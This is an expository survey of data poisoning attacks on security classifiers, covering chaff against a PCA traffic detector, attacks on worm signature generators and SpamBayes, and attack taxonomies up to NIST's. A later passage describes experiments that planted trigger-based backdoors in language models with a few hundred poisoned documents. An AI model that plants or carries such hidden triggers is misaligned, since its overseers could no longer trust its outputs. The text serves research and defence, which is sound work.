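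These results come from attacks designed for ordinary PCA. The globally informed attack, the strongest against the original detector, was the weakest against ANTIDOTE because the attacker had optimised it for variance. The uninformed attack lost none of its effect. Nelson attributes this to the attack shifting about half the data by a constant amount, so that the detector can't easily tell which half is normal. The MAD also stops giving protection once half the data is contaminated. The two-link attack adds the same amount of chaff in half of all windows, and would turn a line fitted by MAD just as far as one fitted by variance.

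The uninformed attack still did far less damage to ANTIDOTE than the informed attacks did to the original detector. An attacker who knew the operator used ANTIDOTE could probably do more damage, for example by spreading moderate chaff over many windows instead of concentrating it at peaks. Nelson left open what the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE would be, but doubted that any attack could disable it completely.

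### How well the detector worked without an attacker

Other researchers had trouble with the PCA detector even when nobody was attacking it. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues applied it to a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research backbone. They used a later version that measures how widely traffic is spread over addresses and ports, instead of its volume. They inspected the alarms by hand to decide which were false.

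The share of false alarms depended heavily on the number of components. When Ringberg and colleagues grouped Geant's traffic by the router where it entered, the share ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% with two to six components. When they grouped it by incoming link, going from six components to eight raised the share from 9.2% to 31.6%. The best number differed between networks and between ways of grouping the traffic, and none of the standard methods chose it reliably. One method chose two components for Geant's routers when three worked best, which would have tripled the share of false alarms.

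Ringberg and colleagues also found a case of accidental poisoning. On 15 November 2005, an outage on Geant left 75 of its 77 incoming links with no traffic. The detector flagged fewer than 13% of the links because the outage caused so much variance that PCA included it in the normal subspace. They recommended removing large anomalies before training, but warned that this might miss medium-sized ones, which could still distort the model. An attacker who adds only a moderate amount of chaff could avoid removal in the same way.

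Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had even worse results with a version that compares 28 measurements from a single link. To catch 90% of anomalies, they had to accept false alarms on 49% of normal traffic. They thought the main cause was that the method ignores how traffic in each time window depends on earlier windows. When they subtracted the weekly pattern and a running average, the detector caught more than 95% of anomalies with false alarms on 22% of normal traffic.

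Rubinstein and colleagues compared the same detector on the same weeks and changed only the chaff, so the rise in missed floods from 3.67% to 28% was due to poisoning. But the 3.67% comes from the detector's best pair of weeks. In other weeks it missed more floods even without poisoning, and over longer periods it was too unreliable for them to test the boiling frog attack on the real data. The tests therefore overstate how much poisoning would hurt a typical operator, though not what it could do to a detector that works well, because poisoning does less damage to a detector that already works badly.

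An unstable network might even help a patient attacker. If legitimate traffic often changes by several percent from week to week, an operator has little reason to suspect an extra 2% on one route. Rubinstein and colleagues held legitimate traffic patterns steady in their simulations, so they didn't measure how much such changes would help hide an attack.

ANTIDOTE addresses only some of these weaknesses. Nelson thought it might handle outages like Geant's better, since they too are outliers, but didn't test this. Someone still has to choose the number of components, and ANTIDOTE treats each five-minute window separately, which was Brauckhoff and colleagues' main objection to the original method. They proposed using the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which also models how traffic depends on earlier windows. Nelson noted that the expansion's resistance to poisoning still needed testing.

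## What control the attackers needed, and how realistic it was

The six attacks differed greatly in what they required of the attacker. A dictionary attack on SpamBayes requires a word list and a way to send email, while poisoning a backbone network's anomaly detector requires control of a router, or of customers' machines, at one of the network's sites. The table compares what each attacker could do and had to know, and how closely the tests resembled a system in use.

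| Case | What the attacker inserted | Who labelled it | What the attacker had to know | Amount | Retraining | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere detector | Points just inside the boundary | The detector itself, as normal | The algorithm, the features and the sphere's position | 649 points to move the mean half a radius, given 1,000 clean points | In rounds, as data arrive | Formulas; experiments on web traffic came later |
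| Polygraph, fake flows | Harmless flows sent with each worm | A honeypot or port-scan rule, wrongly | The algorithm and strings common in legitimate traffic | One or two fakes per worm (50% or 67% of the pool) | One run per test | Reimplementation |
| Polygraph, red herrings | Spurious tokens inside real worms | An initial classifier, correctly | How the learner chooses tokens | 400 two-byte tokens | After every sample, in the simulation | Polygraph's own learner and a simulated outbreak |
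| Autograph | Fragments of a legitimate request | A port-scan rule, wrongly | The text of the request | 3,000 connections from two machines | About every ten minutes | Autograph's own code, run offline |
| SpamBayes, dictionary attack | Email text full of ordinary words | Recipients, correctly | The victim's language | 101 messages added to 10,000 | Weekly | Deployed software, on archived mail |
| PCA detector | Extra traffic on one route | Nobody; the detector took most traffic as normal | Traffic on the link where the chaff enters | 10% more traffic for a week | Weekly | Published method, on recorded traffic |

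None of these attackers could alter data the defender had already stored. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), attackers seldom have direct access to a training database, but they can add to it, for example through honeypots that collect malware.

### Comparing the amounts

SpamBayes failed with 1% poisoned data and Polygraph with 50%, but comparing these percentages can exaggerate how much more fragile SpamBayes was. The 1% is a share of messages, and each attack message contained a whole word list. Messages built from the Usenet list made up about three quarters of the training data when measured in tokens. Both figures matter, because the number of attack messages determines how far each word's score moves and their length determines how many words are affected.

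The 50% figure for Polygraph is a share of a small pool of flows. Perdisci and colleagues used pools of 10 to 30 flows, so the attacker supplied between 5 and 20 fakes. The worm sends these automatically as it spreads, and adding a second fake per worm takes its author almost no extra work.

The 10% for the PCA detector is the volume of chaff relative to the normal average traffic on the links along one route. It isn't a share of the training examples, because chaff changes the existing five-minute measurements without adding new ones. On a busy link, even a few percent is a lot of data to send for a week.

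The attack on Autograph required thousands of connections, but two machines were enough to make them. Chung and Mok used only two to keep the experiment simple and saw no technical difficulty in using 10 or 100 times as many. The red herring attack needed no extra data, because the spurious tokens fit into the exploit's existing padding.

### What the attackers had to find out

The attackers generally had to know how the detector learned. Several also had to estimate what the defender's legitimate data looked like without seeing it.

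Perdisci and colleagues expected the strings they had found for their fake flows to be common on other networks, because the recorded requests involved many servers and browsers. The strings' frequencies would change over time, but an attacker could measure them again a few weeks or days before releasing the worm. But the strings came from the same network as the test traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do with measurements from another network.

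Chung and Mok's attacker had to wait for one batch of suspicious flows to expire before sending the next, but didn't know Autograph's settings and so had to guess how long it kept them. The default was 30 minutes, and Chung and Mok assumed that no operator would choose more than 90, because the pool would become too large. They also found that, on some networks, a machine could quickly get itself marked as a scanner by sending connection requests with a combination of settings that never occurs in normal traffic. Most networks drop or reject such requests, and Autograph counts each one as a failed connection.

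Newsome and colleagues thought a spam filter attack tailored to one person's mail would probably work but wouldn't earn a spammer any money. They suggested a spammer could instead use the jargon of a profession, which would affect many people's mail at once.

### Labels and retraining

More accurate labelling would have stopped the fake flows and the attack on Autograph, but not the red herrings or the dictionary attack, because the samples in those two attacks really were worms or spam.

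Newsome and colleagues noted that a careful user who understands this might hesitate to mark a message as spam if it is filled with phrases from job offers, for fear of losing a real offer. But if the filter treats unmarked mail as legitimate, it will then learn to accept similar spam. They also suggested training on malicious samples that didn't come from an attacker, but this would be difficult during a worm outbreak, when the worm's author writes all the samples.

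Retraining less often slows a gradual attack. Ten rounds against the sphere detector take ten days if it retrains daily and ten weeks if it retrains weekly. But the model also takes longer to learn legitimate changes. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes the ability to adapt as both the reason machine learning is useful in security and a source of vulnerability.

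Infrequent retraining also gives little protection against attacks that need only one round. A dictionary attacker has to get about 100 messages into the next training set of 10,000, and a longer interval between retrainings gives the attacker more time to send them.

Frequent relearning can also help the attacker. Perdisci and colleagues proposed combining fake flows with red herrings, which are tokens that the worm includes at first and later drops. If Polygraph happened to produce a good conjunction or token-subsequence signature, it would stop working when the worm dropped those tokens, and Polygraph would have to learn a new one. If the attacker had an independent 37% chance of defeating all three signature types each time, the rate in the runs with one fake flow per worm, the attack would succeed at least once in three rounds 75% of the time. In practice the rounds would not be fully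 independent, since Polygraph could reuse its earlier samples.

### How close the tests came to real use

SpamBayes was the only one of these systems with many users. Chung and Mok chose Autograph partly because it was one of the few signature generators they could obtain. Privacy rules also kept them from collecting the normal traffic that some other systems needed. Newsome and colleagues described the sphere detector as hypothetical, but Kloft and Laskov later tested a version of it on real web requests.

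All the experiments used recorded or simulated data, so they didn't test whether an operator would notice the attack. Some attacks would have been conspicuous, such as 101 emails that each contained 90,000 different words, or a 10% rise in traffic on a single route. The red herrings would have been harder to spot because they were in padding that looks random in any polymorphic worm.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

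In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account of Google's experience, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein didn't report whether any of them made the filter less accurate.

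Unlike the attackers in the six cases, these attackers could supply false labels themselves. A spammer who controls many email accounts can send spam to them and mark it as legitimate. The messages don't need misleading words. The aim is to get spam through, as in the pseudospam attack on SpamBayes, but the spammer doesn't have to rely on real users leaving the messages unmarked.

Bursztein recommended limiting how much training data any one user or internet address can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. These measures make mass reporting more expensive, although criminals can buy accounts and addresses on black markets. They would do little against a dictionary attack, in which many honest users each report a few messages.

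Bursztein also advised running each newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much its decisions had changed. An attack like Boiling Frog could pass this check by shifting the classifier only slightly at each retraining. A third measure is to require every new version to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal content correctly before it goes into use. This could reveal a gradual decline that comparisons between successive versions miss, but it would catch a focused attack only if the set contained messages similar to the target.

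Attackers also use feedback systems to harm legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein classed this as a kind of data poisoning and also described a black-market post on using Google to damage a competitor. The ratings campaign shows that people will organise to feed a system false information about a target, though it doesn't show that anyone corrupted a trained classifier.

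There is much less evidence of real dictionary attacks, apart from the few emails Nelson found that resembled one.

For worm signature generators, the evidence is missing mostly because the systems saw limited use. Newsome and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no automatic system was yet widely deployed, and that the copies of any one worm were still nearly identical. Worm authors therefore had little reason to disguise their worms from such systems, let alone poison them. Without wide deployment, researchers couldn't observe how much harmless traffic entered a working suspicious pool, how quickly new signatures reached the filters, or how worm authors responded, so the simulated outbreaks had to rely on assumptions about all three.

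### Share of the data or number of examples

Researchers in this period often described an attack's strength by its share of the training data. In SpamBayes, the scoring formula makes an attack's effect depend on this share. The word in the earlier example appears in 20 of 5,000 hams and 2 of 5,000 spams, and 101 attack messages raise its raw score from 0.09 to 0.83. If the filter has ten times as much clean mail, with the word equally common, the same 101 messages raise the score only to 0.38. With a hundred times as much, they raise it to 0.13. To reach 0.83, the attacker would need ten times as many messages in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second.

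Recent experiments on language models gave a very different result. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Each document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

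The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would mean about 600 times as much poisoned text.

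Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But they tested only a few simple backdoors, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in a model's initial training would survive realistic safety training.

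If a word never appears in clean mail, its score in a word-count filter also depends on the number of attack messages containing it, not on their share of the training mail. After 101 spams containing such a word, SpamBayes gives it a score of 0.995, however much other mail it has seen. The word resembles a backdoor trigger, which an attacker can choose because it almost never appears in ordinary text. More clean data then adds little evidence against the association the attacker wants the model to learn.

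A dictionary attacker can't rely on rare words, because the aim is to block legitimate mail that other people write. The words in that mail also appear in the clean training messages, and each additional legitimate message containing one of them lowers that word's spam score. The spammer can't add a rare word to a customer's email the way a backdoor attacker can later add a rare trigger to an input.

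Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name "Michael". A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction for prompts that didn't mention Michael, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to less than 5%. After training on the combined lists, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names.

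Extra training time didn't explain the result, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero, as did removing the names from the prompts. With 100,000 clean lists, the model still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour.

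Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so either could account for the German trait. The training method favours small changes to the model, and here the smallest change is to associate the trait with the task. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The model gives the strength of the backdoor as

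L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength for 5,000 poisoned examples is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3%. The formula doesn't cover every case, since one of the models tested learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

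Clarke and colleagues also found this effect outside language models, in a small network they trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The network then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

SpamBayes computes each word's score from that word's own counts, so it has no comparable mechanism for attributing a spam label to one of two words that always occur together. If both appear only in the attacker's spam, both get high scores. Clean mail containing one of them lowers that word's score but doesn't raise the other's. A neural network adjusts all its parameters together, so clean examples can change which feature it associates with the attacker's behaviour.

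This difference affects defences that test examples before training on them. RONI's small test filters make a dictionary message look more harmful than it would be in the full training set. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the opposite error can occur with neural networks, because poisoned data that look harmless when tested alone can create a backdoor once the defender adds the rest of the training data.

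## How the attacks were sorted into integrity and availability, 2006–2011

In March 2006, before most of these attacks were published, Barreno and colleagues in the Berkeley group proposed classifying attacks on learning systems by how the attacker influences the learner, what kind of security failure results, and how specific the attacker is about which inputs the learner gets wrong. Later papers from the group kept all three axes but redefined availability.

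### The three axes

The influence axis separates causative attacks (poisoning) from exploratory attacks, which do not affect training. An exploratory attacker might send inputs to the detector to find out which ones it lets through.

The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get the detector to accept an intrusion as normal, from availability attacks, which make the detector unusable.

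The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a small set, to indiscriminate ones, which concern a broad class. For example, an attack is targeted if the intruder needs one particular exploit to get through, and indiscriminate if any working exploit would do. Barreno and colleagues described this axis as a continuous range.

The three choices are independent, which gives eight classes. The paper used "attack" only for attempts to subvert the learner, and called attempts on the computers it protects "intrusions". By that usage, a worm is an intrusion, and the attack is the misleading tokens its author adds to it.

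### What the terms borrow from computer security

Computer security traditionally aims to keep information secret (confidentiality), prevent unauthorised changes (integrity) and keep systems working for their legitimate users (availability). In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) defined integrity and availability specifically for detectors. A detector's integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and its availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. False negatives violate the integrity goal, and false positives tend to violate the availability goal.

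This use of "integrity" is narrower than the traditional one, under which any poisoning attack could count as an integrity violation because it corrupts the training data. The Berkeley scheme classifies attacks by what the detector does afterwards, so a dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an availability attack.

An attacker can cause denial of service without causing false positives. In one example from the 2010 paper, a spammer sends out a large campaign with the victim's address as the sender. Bounced messages, automatic replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail, even if the spam filter classifies every legitimate message correctly. In another, an attacker delays everyone's mail by sending many emails with images, which the filter takes much longer to analyse than text. Both are exploratory availability attacks. The paper reports finding few attacks of this kind on the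 learning part of a system, and suggests that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to cause denial of service.

### Two definitions of availability

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. They called it a broader class than integrity attacks. Their example involved only false positives, though. In it, an attacker makes an intrusion detector reject many legitimate web connections, which may force the administrator to switch the detector off.

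Two years later, Nelson and colleagues defined availability attacks simply as those that create false positives. Barreno's dissertation of the same year and the 2010 paper say that such attacks cause denial of service, "usually via false positives". The 2008 and 2010 papers cite the original taxonomy but don't mention that the definition changed.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses both definitions of availability. Its list of terms repeats the 2006 wording, in which false positives and false negatives make the system unusable. The explanation below the list describes an availability violation as a denial of service in which the detector wrongly filters out benign inputs.

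The same attack can fall into different categories under the two definitions. Suppose a filter receives 600 spam messages and 400 legitimate ones, and poisoning makes it mislabel half of each. This is an availability attack under the 2006 definition, but it violates both integrity and availability under the later one. If the filter instead lets in all 600 spam messages and blocks no legitimate mail, it is just as useless, but this is an indiscriminate integrity attack under the later definition.

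Huang and colleagues also added a third kind of violation, privacy, in which the attacker gets confidential information out of the learner. This restores something close to the traditional goal of confidentiality. Barreno, a member of the same group, had already pointed out that a hospital's spam filter, trained on the staff's email, might hold sensitive medical information in its internal state. A privacy attack is exploratory if the attacker only queries the finished system, and causative if the attacker plants training data that makes the system reveal something about other people's data. None of the six cases is a privacy attack.

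### Where each case belongs

All the attacks in the table are causative. The classifications are those of the Berkeley group, which also devised three of the cases itself.

| Attack | Violation | Specificity | Who classified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere detector | Integrity | Targeted | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 |
| Red herrings against Polygraph | Integrity | Either | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
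| Correlated outlier attack on Polygraph | Availability | Either | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
| Allergy attacks | Availability | Either | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Availability | Indiscriminate | Nelson and colleagues, 2008 |
| Focused attack on SpamBayes | Availability | Targeted | Nelson and colleagues, 2008 |
| Chaff against the PCA detector | Integrity | Targeted | Huang and colleagues, 2011 |

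Nelson and colleagues had already classified the worm attacks the same way in 2008. They called the allergy attacks and the correlated outlier attack causative availability attacks, and the attacks on Polygraph's conjunction learner causative integrity attacks. The group's 2009 pseudospam attack is also an integrity attack. The 2010 survey lists Kearns and Li's theorem in all four causative classes because their adversary can cause errors of either kind.

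The survey leaves out Perdisci and colleagues' fake flows, which appear in neither its table nor its reference list. By the survey's definitions, their attack on Polygraph's conjunction and token-subsequence signatures is a causative integrity attack, because it lets the worm through. Their attack on Bayes signatures is harder to classify, for the same reason the correlated outlier attack is.

### Which attacks came from the taxonomy

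The 2006 paper analysed only one poisoning attack in detail, the one on the sphere detector. It cited work on evading spam filters and Kearns and Li's theorem, but none of the attacks on worm signature generators. Newsome and colleagues published theirs that September, and Chung and Mok presented the allergy attack at the same conference. The worm attacks hadn't shaped the Berkeley group's scheme, so they gave the group a way to test it.

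Newsome and colleagues divided attacks differently, into red herrings and inseparability attacks. Red herrings fit the integrity class well because they are meant to get later worms past the signature. Inseparability attacks do not fit a single class in the Berkeley scheme, because they force the defender to choose between many false positives and many false negatives.

The SpamBayes attacks, by contrast, came partly from the taxonomy, which Barreno used to look for kinds of attack that researchers had neglected. Most known attacks on spam filters were exploratory integrity attacks, in which spammers disguised their messages to get past a filter that had already been trained. The group instead designed two causative availability attacks, one indiscriminate and one targeted. Stern and colleagues had already poisoned a filter with common words in 2004, but neither the 2008 paper nor the 2010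 survey cites their study.

Huang and colleagues gave a practical reason for this choice too. People who use SpamBayes to filter their own mail have no motive to mislabel it, and it is hard to trick them into marking spam as legitimate but much easier to get them to mark a strange message as spam. The group therefore considered integrity attacks that depended on false "legitimate" labels unrealistic, and looked for attacks that needed only "spam" labels. They noted that web-based mail was different, because some of its users may be malicious. The spammers who later reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" were such users.

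The PCA detector has no labels to falsify, so Huang and colleagues thought both integrity and availability attacks on it might be feasible, but they tested only integrity attacks.

Huang and colleagues also separated attackers by how they can change the data. In an insertion model, the attacker can add only a limited number of examples but can write them freely, as with email. In an alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples but only to a limited extent, as when chaff (extra traffic sent by the attacker) adds to measurements that also include other people's traffic. Both models can apply to integrity and availability attacks.

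### Cases that don't fit neatly

The correlated outlier attack violates availability if the defender sets a low threshold and integrity if the defender sets a high one, even though the attacker sends the same worms in both cases.

The Berkeley papers list this only as an availability attack. Newsome and colleagues expected false negatives to be the more common outcome, because few sites would tolerate many false positives. They considered either outcome a success for the attacker. A fuller classification would list the attack under both integrity and availability, or make its category depend on the defender's threshold.

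The dictionary attack is clearly an availability attack when judged by the filter's errors, but the attacker's motive fits an integrity attack, because the spammer that Nelson and colleagues had in mind wants people to see advertisements. The taxonomy classifies the damage to the filter, which for this spammer is only a way to get the advertisements seen.

The focused attack fits the later definition of availability but not the original one from 2006, which required a targeted availability attack to make the system unusable for one person or service. A company whose spam filter blocks one rival bid still has a filter that works well on the rest of its mail, and may never notice the loss. The attack counts as an availability attack only if blocking a single legitimate message is enough.

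The taxonomy also has no place for the "unsure" label in SpamBayes. The 2010 paper limited its analysis to two classes, on the grounds that most systems make one basic distinction, such as between spam that the user never sees and everything else. By that standard, an unsure message is not a false positive, but Nelson and colleagues had counted legitimate messages labelled unsure as misclassified. For the Usenet word list and the smaller training sets, the attack's success rate was 24% counting only legitimate messages labelled spam, and 53% counting those labelled unsure as well.

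### Attacks as a game

The 2010 paper, which first circulated as a technical report in 2008, used the taxonomy to describe a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender moves first by choosing a learning algorithm. In a causative attack, the attacker then chooses one procedure for influencing the training data and another for choosing the inputs that the trained detector will face. In an exploratory attack, the attacker has only the second procedure. The defender's algorithm learns a classifier f from the training data, and the attacker's second procedure can take account of both the data and the classifier. The result of the game is the defender's total cost,

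cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y)

where the sum runs over the new inputs x, f(x) is the label that the classifier gives each input, and y is its true label. For simplicity, the authors assumed that whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make, and the other two axes determine the cost function C. C assigns cost to false negatives in an integrity attack and to false positives in an availability attack. It assigns cost to a few inputs in a targeted attack and to many in an indiscriminate one.

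Suppose a filter misses 30 of 600 spam messages and blocks 10 of 400 legitimate ones. A dictionary attack then makes it miss only 10 spam messages but block 144 legitimate ones. If each relevant error adds one point to the penalty, the attack raises the penalty from 10 to 144 in a game scored on false positives, but lowers it from 30 to 10 in a game scored on false negatives. For a focused attack, the penalty depends only on what happens to the target message.

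The red herring attack has two parts. The attacker puts spurious tokens in the training worms, then leaves some of them out of later worms. The attacks on the sphere and PCA detectors also have two parts, since the attacker first shifts what the detector classifies as normal and then sends the intrusion or flood. In the allergy and SpamBayes attacks, the attacker only has to influence training, because the inputs that the detector then gets wrong are other people's web requests and emails.

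The two players can also repeat the game, each learning from earlier rounds and trying to do well over all of them. This version suits gradual attacks such as Boiling Frog better than a single-round game.

The cost function counts the labels that the filter assigns but omits one part of the dictionary attack, in which the user gives up on the filter and then sees all the spam. To represent the spammer's profit, the model would also have to include the user's decision.

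### Matching defences to classes

The group had suggested defences for each class from the start. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularization against all causative attacks. A regularized learner minimises

errors on the training data + λ × complexity of the classifier

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher λ gives all the data less influence, including the attacker's, but also makes the detector slower to adapt to real changes.

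They added randomization as a defense against targeted causative attacks. These attacks depend on moving the boundary just past one point, so an attacker who can't be sure where the boundary lies has to push it further. Suppose an attacker needs to move the sphere detector's mean by half a radius, and the detector has 1,000 clean points and never discards data. If the detector might randomly shrink its sphere by up to 5%, the attacker would have to move the mean 0.55 radii to be sure of success. By the earlier formula, this takes at least 734 points instead of 649. However, random changes to the boundary also cause more errors on ordinary traffic.

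For exploratory attacks, the main proposal was to hide information about the detector. The paper described all these defences as speculative and left their effectiveness to future research.

The suggested defences against causative attacks were the same for integrity and availability, so knowing which kind of error an attacker wanted didn't help a defender choose between regularization and randomization. The distinction matters more for detecting an attack. Barreno and colleagues suggested testing a retrained detector on a special set of known intrusions and their variants. This test could reveal an integrity attack, but a detector that had started to block everything would pass it. To detect an availability attack, the defender also needs legitimate examples in the test set.

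By 2010, Barreno and colleagues had more specific proposals. For exploratory attacks, they discussed choosing features that are hard to disguise and limiting or falsifying the feedback that attackers get from their probes. For causative attacks, they described two general strategies, removing harmful training data and making the learner less sensitive to it. RONI, which follows the first strategy, stopped the dictionary attack but not the focused attack. Both are availability attacks, so whether an attack was indiscriminate or targeted predicted RONI's success better than the type of violation did.

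The second strategy draws on robust statistics, which studies how much a small share of bad data can distort a result. One measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the share of the data that an attacker must control to push the result arbitrarily far. ANTIDOTE follows this strategy by using medians, which have a breakdown point of one half.

The 2010 paper also considered an attacker with complete control of the training data. It suggested combining the predictions of several classifiers, each built to resist attack in a different way, and giving more weight to those that have done well so far. For some versions of this method, theorists have proved that the combined classifier's average loss approaches that of the best single classifier as the number of rounds grows. The defender doesn't need to know in advance which classifier will be best, and can add a new one when an attack exposes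 a weakness. But the guarantee is only relative to the classifiers in the set, so if one attack defeats all of them, the combination can fail too.

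## What availability and integrity poisoning mean in later taxonomies

The Berkeley group defined integrity and availability for detectors, which either flag an input or let it through. After 2011, researchers increasingly poisoned other classifiers too, such as ones that read handwriting or street signs. In this later work, "availability" came to mean a general loss of accuracy, and "integrity" errors on inputs the attacker chose.

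### An attack on total accuracy

In 2012 Battista Biggio published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* with Blaine Nelson, who had worked on the SpamBayes attacks, and Pavel Laskov, who had analysed the sphere detector. A support vector machine (SVM) is a common classifier that separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible on each side. The paper calls its attack causative, the Berkeley group's term, and describes its aim as reducing the SVM's accuracy as much as possible.

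The attacker adds one training point with a fixed label and has to decide where to put it. To measure the damage, the attacker uses a separate set of labelled examples and computes

L = Σ max(0, 1 − y f(z))

where the sum runs over these examples, y is the true class of example z (+1 or −1), and f(z) is the score that the poisoned SVM gives it. An example adds nothing if its score is at least 1 on the correct side. A score of 0.5 on the wrong side adds 1.5, whichever class the example belongs to. The formula therefore treats false positives and false negatives alike.

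To find the best position, the attacker copies a real training example and flips the copy's label. The attacker then moves this point in small steps in the direction that increases L fastest, retrains the SVM after each step, and stops when the gain becomes negligible.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed the attacker knew all the training data, which they considered unrealistic in general but useful for finding the worst case.

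Total error is a natural measure here because misreading a 7 as a 1 is no worse than the reverse. Neither digit represents an attack, so which error is called a false positive is only a convention. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account, describes the attack's goal as making the SVM misclassify as many samples as possible.

In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) connected this goal to availability. They wrote that an attacker who induces as many errors as possible, of any kind, aims to cause a denial of service. A classifier that makes enough errors becomes useless to the people who rely on it.

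This partly revives the Berkeley group's 2006 definition, which covered both kinds of error. But that definition also required the system to become effectively unusable, and an attack that maximises test error may not go that far. For example, a digit reader that is wrong 15% of the time may still be useful for some purposes.

### How two surveys define the terms

Biggio and Roli kept the Berkeley group's practice of classifying attacks separately by the type of violation and by which inputs they affect. In an integrity violation, the attacker aims "to evade detection without compromising normal system operation". In an availability violation, the attacker compromises functions that legitimate users need.

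Biggio and Roli also used a third axis, for the kind of error. An error-specific attacker wants an input assigned to a particular wrong class, while an error-generic attacker accepts any wrong class. Some researchers had called these attacks "targeted" and "indiscriminate", but Biggio and Roli avoided those terms because they already described which inputs an attack affects.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorts the attacks into three classes. An indiscriminate attacker tries to "maximize the classification error" on clean test samples, meaning untampered ones. A targeted attacker wants errors only on "a specific set" of clean samples and leaves the system working normally for everyone else. In backdoor poisoning, the model errs on any input to which the attacker has added a trigger.

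Cinà and colleagues still list the type of violation and the choice of inputs as separate properties, but they treat indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack, and targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity attacks. This leaves no obvious place for the Berkeley group's category of targeted availability attacks, such as the focused attack on SpamBayes, or for its category of indiscriminate integrity attacks, such as one that makes a filter let in all spam while still delivering all legitimate mail.

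### NIST's four poisoning classes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, intended to give other standards and guides a common vocabulary. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Its classification of poisoning draws on Cinà and colleagues' survey, which Oprea co-wrote. It divides poisoning attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, into four classes.

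| Poisoning class | What the attacker does | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Makes the model worse on all inputs | Availability |
| Targeted | Changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs | Integrity |
| Backdoor | Makes the model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger | Integrity |
| Model | Alters the model directly, for example by sending false updates in federated learning | Either |

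The first three classes describe an attack's effect, while the fourth, model poisoning, describes its method, so a model poisoning attack can also be targeted or plant a backdoor.

The report's general definition of availability is in terms of "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, which is close to the traditional meaning in computer security. Its chapter on poisoning instead describes "indiscriminate degradation" of the model. A model that answers immediately but is often wrong fits the poisoning chapter's description well, but it counts as an availability failure under the general definition only if "reliable access" includes getting correct answers.

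An attack can delay a model's answers without making them wrong, as in the "sponge" poisoning that Cinà and colleagues describe. The Berkeley group described a similar case, in which a spammer slows a mail filter with images, but that attacker did not interfere with the filter's training.

NIST defines integrity attacks more broadly than the Berkeley group does. Under NIST's definition, an integrity attack makes a system fail at its intended task and produce predictions that "align with the adversary's objective". Read literally, this could include the dictionary attack, because the attacker wants the filter to label legitimate mail as spam. In practice, NIST distinguishes integrity attacks from availability attacks mainly by how many inputs they affect.

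### NIST's account of the early attacks

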